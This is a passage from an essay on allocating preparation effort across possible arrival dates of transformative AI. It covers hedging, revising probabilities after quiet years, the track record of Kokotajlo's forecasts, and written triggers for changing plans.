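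Early arrival should also get priority in this year's budget because preparations for it must be made before the end of 2029. Suppose the planner will spend the same amount every year through 2050. Even the 17% share for early arrival is then about four of the 24 years' budget, and only three years remain before the end of 2029. If work on later dates can wait without losing any value, the planner should spend everything on early arrival for now and turn to later dates if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029.

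Greenblatt's last argument is that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI arrives early. This could persuade even a planner who thinks late work has more leverage. In the second set of figures in the table, the weights are 27, 48 and 82. Work that helps only with late arrival is worth 82 per unit. Work aimed at early arrival is worth 27 plus some share of the 130 for the two later dates, so it is worth more than late-only work if it keeps more than about 42% of its value at those dates. A safety technique that works only on today's kind of AI might keep much less than that, but a trained team of testers might keep more.

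### The case for late arrival

Projects that compound need to start early, even if they are meant for a late arrival. Ord's examples include founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, training students and rising through a government. In 2009, he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he thinks they have had thousands of times as much impact as he would have had alone. This is a success story, and many organisations founded in 2009 no longer exist. But if a movement like this will be needed in 2040, founding it in 2038 would be too late.

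Ord had worked out much of this reasoning in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on the timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk. He argued that people are nearsighted about time. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so someone who works on it early may solve the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

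Other work is worth more the earlier it happens. A change of direction does more good before people have gone far in the wrong one, and a skill is useful for longer if learned young. Growth is the strongest case, because an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also allowed for *serial depth*, meaning that some research has to go through many stages in order, which adding people at the end can't speed up, though he was least certain about this.

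In 2014 he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, and concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on growth, skills and direction. That decade has passed, so his argument now favours direct work on specific problems for someone preparing for 2029, but still favours growth for someone preparing for 2045. The essay therefore helps planners decide how to spend each share of the budget more than which date to prepare for. The share for late arrival should go mostly to things that people can redirect, such as money, influence and trained staff, rather than to detailed plans for systems that nobody has designed.

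The world will also have changed if transformative AI arrives late. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead AI development, China may have caught up in making chips or invaded Taiwan, and AI may have caused double-digit unemployment. Greenblatt argues that such changes make late arrival so hard to plan for that they are a reason to work on early scenarios. Ord sees them as a reason to keep working on ideas that seem politically impossible now, because mass unemployment could make voters demand them. Both can be right, since this uncertainty makes it more useful to have a range of ideas ready than a detailed plan.

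A more systematic comparison, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), considers AI research becoming fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It points out that the good done by preventing an AI takeover depends on two things:

good done = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

Preventing a takeover is worth less if the future it saves is likely to go badly for other reasons, such as a handful of people seizing power. People who favour planning for early dates usually talk about the reduction in risk instead. One of the two authors estimated that the future would be 29% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, and the other estimated 54%. Work aimed at 2027 would therefore have to reduce the risk by about that much more than work aimed at 2035 to be the better choice. They also rated 2045 lower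 than 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

They don't put much trust in these figures, and say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. Their more useful conclusion is that leverage depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers can start work immediately, so they may do most good by planning for early arrival. Money is harder to spend well in a hurry, which favours dates closer to 2035. People trying to improve how the future goes *after* a takeover has been avoided should tentatively focus on dates more than ten years away, because society is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives that late. Greenblatt calls a similar point the counterargument he has most sympathy with. An organisation could reasonably use different leverage figures for its staff and its grants.

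### Projects that may finish too late

Anyone planning a long project also has to allow for the chance that transformative AI arrives before the project has an effect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

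But the 80% assumes the book would have done equal good whenever AI arrived. Suppose it would have done three times as much good in the worlds where AI arrives within five years, because fewer people there would have heard the argument. A book that appeared instantly would then be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the real book would be worth 0.8, or 57% as much. If the multiplier were ten instead of three, the real book would be worth 29% as much as the instant one.

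The planner gives early arrival a higher probability than Ord does. After the announcement, the planner's chance of arrival by the end of 2031 is about 40%, so a five-year book started now would keep 60% of its value if only probability is counted. It would keep 41% with the leverage figures that favour early work, and 71% with those that favour late work. Even at 41%, the book would be the right choice if its full value was at least two and a half times that of a quick project that would be useful whatever the arrival date.

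Ord acknowledges that early work has extra value because so few people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. But he argues that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. In the interview he allows that a five-year project might lose 50% of its value, which would hardly matter if it would otherwise have had ten or a hundred times the impact. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. In the other half of cases, the best option is only slightly better than a quick one, and the chance of early arrival is enough to favor the quick one.

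### Hedging and betting

Planners *hedge* against early arrival when they give it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify but continue to prepare for later dates. For example, they might give early arrival 48% of the budget when its probability is 27%. They *bet* on early arrival when they plan as though later dates won't happen, for instance by spending the whole budget on it with no way to recover if 2029 passes without transformative AI.

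Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge much more than they do. He worries about the opposite mistake among people who already work on making the arrival of AI go well. He thinks they hedge strongly and that some may have started to bet on early arrival, though he isn't sure because nobody knows everything they are working on. One reader disagreed, arguing that much of the research on problems other than keeping AI under control already assumes a late date and would be of no use if AI arrived soon. The Multiplier post suggests that the current division of effort in AI safety is probably not far from the one its leverage figures support.

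This matters to a planner because the shares should describe everybody's effort combined. Suppose the planner accepts the figures that favour early work, which recommend 48%, 28% and 24%, but finds that other people already divide their effort 70%, 20% and 10%. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit is proportional to each period's weight divided by the effort already there. That is 81/70 for early arrival and 41/10 for late arrival, so the planner's next unit would do about three and a half times as much good on late arrival. Someone can therefore believe that early arrival deserves the largest share and still be right to work on late arrival. (The leverage figures mustn't already include a bonus for how few people work on early arrival, or the planner would count crowding twice.)

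Ord prefers that people specialise, so that somebody is working on every plausible period without each person having to cover them all. Someone who already works at an AI company or in a senior government post can act now, and a student with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up just because transformative AI might arrive first.

If people specialise, many will turn out to have prepared for the wrong date, and fear of this can distort their choices. Ord observes that people imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work pointless, but feeling foolish doesn't show that the decision was wrong. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt noticed that the same fear can also discourage people from preparing for an early arrival. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years preparing for an unlikely early date, because the work will probably look like a waste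 afterwards. A planner who wants both kinds of work done may need to promise in advance not to judge people by which date turned out to be right.

### Measures that need a date and measures that don't

Some spending doesn't have to be divided between early and late dates, because it is useful whenever AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues favour such investments. They class waiting to see what happens to jobs before helping workers as a measure that depends on a particular date. Waiting assumes that AI will arrive late, although it may not feel like a bet because it involves doing nothing. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state such assumptions openly.

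They also recommend different assumptions for different areas of policy. Measures against dangerous capabilities should assume the earlier plausible dates, because being caught unprepared does far more harm than building testing facilities too soon. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts, because these investments take years to produce results, and stopping and restarting them whenever the forecasts change would waste much of the money.

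A measure that works at every arrival date will usually be less effective at any particular date than one designed for it. The weights determine how effective it must be to be the better choice. With the figures that favour early work, a unit spent on a measure designed for arrival by 2029 is worth 81, and a unit spent on a measure that worked perfectly at every date would be worth 81 + 48 + 41 = 170. The general measure is therefore better if it is more than 48% (81/170) as effective as the specialised one. This threshold equals early arrival's share of the budget.

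That calculation requires the general measure to be ready by 2029, and many of those that Sarma and colleagues recommend might not be. They acknowledge that much of the institutional preparation they describe wouldn't be ready in time if the earliest credible dates are right. A government testing centre that opened in 2030 would lose the 81 and be worth at most 89. It would have to be at least 91% as effective at later dates as the specialised measure is at the early one, so a centre that opens in 2028 with half the staff could easily be the better investment.

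## Revising the plan as the date approaches and passes

The planner's probabilities are from December 2026, and they will become outdated even if nothing happens, because each year that passes without transformative AI is ruled out as an arrival date.

### What a quiet year does

Suppose the planner spreads the 27% evenly, giving about 9.1% to each of 2027, 2028 and 2029. If nothing has arrived by the end of 2028, the planner drops the 18.2% that belonged to the first two years and rescales the remaining 81.8% to add up to 100%. The chance of arrival in 2029 is then 9.1/81.8, or about 11%. In general, if p was the chance of arrival by some date and r is the part of it that belonged to the years now over, the new chance is

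(p − r) / (1 − r)

If the planner learns nothing except that transformative AI hasn't arrived, the whole distribution changes like this:

| | December 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by the end of 2029 | 27% | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| Arrival in 2030–2036 | 32% | 35% | 39% | 44% |
| Later or never | 41% | 45% | 50% | 56% |
| Arrival within the next three years | 27% | 28% | 27% | 24% |
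| Median | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 | 2040 |

One quiet year takes the planner back to 20%, 35% and 45%, the figures they had before the researcher spoke.

The chance of arrival within the next three years hardly changes, because years in the 2030s come into range as earlier ones drop out. This is the relevant chance for a preparation that would be as useful in 2031 as in 2029. The benefit scheme had a threshold of 25%. A planner who considered only the researcher's date would cancel it after one quiet year, when the chance of arrival by then had fallen to 20%. But if the same money would buy three more years of cover, the relevant chance is 28%, and the scheme is as well justified as before.

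In practice the planner will also get other evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the estimate for 2029 from 11% back to 27%, and evidence that strong sometimes appears. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought it was likely to arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

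Observers disagree about how strong that news was. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration without any help from AI. He had earlier shown that AI could explain the acceleration if it made each researcher about seven times as fast. He now points out that a company with AI that useful would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and he calculates that their answers imply a speedup of about 1.3 times.

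A quiet year can also make an early date less likely, because the expected signs didn't appear. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) lowers the chance that AI will fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 hadn't brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite possible. It also presents a reasonable case for raising the chance of automation by 2033, since steady growth had made the existing trend more trustworthy, but concludes that the disappointments outweigh it.

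The same evidence can move two people's forecasts in opposite directions. When data suggested that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every seven, one forecaster thought that somebody with 50% on AGI by 2027 should lower their estimate a little, somebody at 20–25% should keep theirs, and somebody at 10% or below should probably raise theirs. This makes sense if the person at 50% had expected even faster progress and the person at 10% had expected slower progress.

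### Honest revisions and dates that always recede

Critics often complain that forecasts always put transformative AI a few years away. To judge whether a forecaster deserves this complaint, they have to know how an honest forecast would change over time.

For a coherent forecaster, today's probability for a fixed date equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. In December 2026 the planner sees a 9.1% chance that transformative AI will arrive in 2027, which would take the probability of arrival by the end of 2029 to 100%. There is a 90.9% chance that it won't, which would take the probability to 20%. The average is

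0.091 × 100% + 0.909 × 20% = 27%

which is where the planner already is. If the planner expected to average 15% a year from now, they should move to 15% today. This is what it means to say that honest revisions aren't predictable.

Mowshowitz makes more or less this argument against people who changed their dates after METR's report. He asks what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say, and thinks they should have made a large part of that change months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. Tadepalli has the opposite worry and calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He thinks Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field is evidence against the idea that AI's help with research now decides who leads, and so should temper the reaction to METR's report.

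The same rule doesn't apply to the median. In the table, it moves from 2034 to 2040 although the planner never changes their mind, because each year that passes without the event removes probability from the early end. An honest forecaster's median would keep moving later if the event didn't happen and there was no other news, so this movement doesn't show whether a forecaster is honest.

A critic should therefore check the forecaster's probability that transformative AI arrives by a fixed date, but correct for the fact that it hasn't arrived in any record we can look back on. The planner thought it ten times as likely that the 27% would fall to 20% as that it would jump to 100%, so the fall alone isn't evidence of a mistake. The critic should compare each new probability with (p − r)/(1 − r), where p is the forecaster's previous probability of arrival by the fixed date and r is the probability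 they gave to arrival in the period that has since passed. The differences should average about zero. A forecaster whose new probabilities are below the implied ones year after year has been giving early dates too much probability, and should have noticed.

The test can also catch mistakes by people with late dates. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of AGI on Metaculus have gone from about 50 years away to about five. Medians drift later when nothing happens, so a median moves that much earlier only if there is a lot of surprising news or forecasters were slow to react to it. Todd found that nearly everyone underestimated the past 18 months of progress, which suggests that some were slow. Forecasters who keep being surprised in the same direction should move their dates until they think the next surprise could go either way.

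More data doesn't always make a forecaster more certain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year's evidence should narrow its forecast of when coding will be automated. The project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if the date seemed to be moving later, because the probability would then be spread over more years. The planner's 80% interval ends in 2078, but after three quiet years it would end some time after 2080 or have no end date.

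### How Kokotajlo's medians have moved

Kokotajlo has been publishing his estimates for longer than most, so his record is a good one to try this on. Lifland compiled it for the AI Futures Project in January 2026. The last row is from the group's April update.

| When | Median for AGI | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | None |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | None |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None |
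| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | None |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding than expected |

The early rows are rough. Lifland inferred the first two from Kokotajlo's estimates of a 30% and later a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The November 2020 figure was for the point of no return, which might come before or after AGI.

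Kokotajlo's date has moved in both directions. It moved earlier by more than forty years, stayed at 2027 for two years, moved later by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026, and then started moving earlier again. Someone who began following him in 2025 would have seen only the delays. The passing of a year probably explains a small part of those delays, and the rest came from him changing his mind.

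In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of arrival by 2040. By early 2026, he gave a 76% chance of arrival by January 2037, which implies at least 76% by 2040. A single rise of this size isn't strange, because a coherent forecaster who starts at 30% can have up to a 39% chance (30/76) of reaching 76% at some point. If the chance were higher than that, the average of the possible later forecasts would be above 30%.

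Giving reasons for a revision lets other people check it. The biggest change, from 2050 to 2030 within a year, has no stated reasons. The changes since February 2025 are much better documented, and in one case Kokotajlo said beforehand what would change his dates. In spring 2025 he expected that any speedup in the growth of task length would be clear by the end of the summer and would make his dates earlier, but in August his median was later.

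Kokotajlo and colleagues gave detailed reasons for their April 2026 revision. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought task lengths were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the task length required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An outsider can compare the doubling time with METR's data, but the shorter requirement is a judgement, and it is harder to know what would have led him to lengthen it instead.

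By August 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 then brought his dates forward again, and it reversed an earlier revision to how much AI would speed up AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed a smaller speedup along the way. METR's report was a surprise about the size of that speedup. If METR is right, the group moved its dates too far in late 2025 because it assumed too small a speedup.

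Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he moved his median earlier, to 2038 by January 2024 and then to 2035 that summer, though he thinks the second change was at least partly due to spending time around people who expected earlier dates. Without a clear record of the reasons, neither a planner nor Lifland can now judge such revisions.

### What a missed date costs

One missed date is weak evidence about a forecaster's calibration, but it can badly damage their reputation. Ord expects some of this damage in 2027, because a vast number of people have heard of *AI 2027*, many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, and most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He worries that the public will then dismiss the wider community along with the authors.

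A critic quoted in *comments on ai 2027* pointed out that the AI 2027 authors' medians for a superhuman coder were later than 2027, so by their own beliefs their warning would probably be "falsified immediately before it is needed".

A co-author later gave reasons for the early year beyond its being their most likely one and the trouble of rewriting the draft. The scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. The co-author also thinks he gave some weight to showing that things could change very soon, though he says nobody explicitly chose the year to help the story spread. Looking back, he thinks it would have been reasonable to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's.

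Another reader defended the choice by comparing it to planning a project. Someone who expects a job to take six months may list steps that add up to only four, leaving two months for delays that nobody can name in advance. A scenario is also a list of steps, so its date tends to be earlier than its authors' median.

Another, more general defence is that a quiet year doesn't refute a warning about a 30% danger. If an engineer says a dam has a 30% chance of failing this year and it holds, the engineer may well have been right, and the town would have wanted the warning anyway. But this defence gets weaker each time it is used. If someone gave a separate 30% warning every year and the warnings were accurate, the chance of five quiet years in a row would be 17%, and the chance of ten would be 3%. The defence also works only if people heard the 30%, and the title *AI 2027* contains a year but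 no percentage.

A forecaster who wants to stay credible after an uneventful year should include the uncertainty in the main forecast. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Somebody else proposed giving three dates, as American universities do when they publish the middle range of their students' test scores. For the planner, those would be a 25% chance by late 2029, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2049. Ord's questioner doubted that most people would follow three numbers. He may be right about conversations with friends, but a government department can manage them.

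Missing a predicted date can also damage the planner's reputation. A minister who wins funding for the testing team by announcing that AI will transform the world by 2029 may lose that funding in January 2030, even though the chance of arrival within the next three years is still 24%.

### Writing down what would change the plan

One sceptic complains that the theory of a sudden take-off fits any level of AI performance, since its supporters can always say the jump is still to come. The complaint is fair if a forecaster never says what they expect to see before the jump. A planner can avoid this problem by writing down now which observations would move the estimated date earlier or later, by how much, and which parts of the plan each would start or stop.

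Suppose the planner checks whether, by the end of 2027, AI can complete ordinary software projects that would take a person several weeks. The planner thinks there is a 90% chance of seeing this if transformative AI is coming in 2028 or 2029, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the planner would put the chance of arrival in those two years at 20% before counting this observation. Seeing it raises the 20% to 36% (a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4), and not seeing it lowers the 20% to 4% (a ratio of 0.1/0.6).

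| Preparation (threshold) | If AI can do it (36%) | If it can't (4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing team (10%) | Keep | Keep only if the 2030s justify it |
| Benefit scheme (25%) | Keep | Stop, unless it is cheap to continue |
| Strict safety rules (33%) | Adopt | Leave in draft |

The two outcomes are equally likely on these numbers, and 36% and 4% average 20%, as they should.

The threshold for continuing a preparation is lower than the threshold for starting it, because the planner can't get back the money already spent. If setting up the benefit scheme took half its total cost, continuing it costs only the other half, and the threshold falls from 25% to 12.5%.

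Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for revising the assumptions behind late dates. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The indicators they would follow include the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, scores on privately held benchmarks, and researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them. They think annual reviews would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. They would use capability tests to guide safety measures and observed job losses to guide help for workers. However, a benefit scheme that takes two years to build would need an earlier signal than job losses.

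They intend these triggers to prompt *reassessment*, not to set off a measure automatically, and they trust several imperfect signals more than any single metric. The software trigger shows why. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy and cheap to check, AI can handle tasks about 20 times as long as it can on METR's standard set. (The analyst had expected a factor of about four.) On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it can handle tasks only a half to a third as long as on METR's set. An AI that managed ten-hour tasks on METR's set might therefore complete an easily checked project of five working weeks but fail at typical company tasks longer than about five hours, so whether it had set off the trigger would depend on who chose the projects.

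Anthropic's own threshold faces the same difficulty. Cotra explains that the company's safety policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic already has. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values both below and above the required doubling, and if Tadepalli is right about the extra computing power, the second condition is also open to argument.

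Even if a trigger is written down in advance, someone will still have to judge whether it has been met. The planner should also write down who will decide, what evidence they will be allowed to see, and by what date they have to answer.
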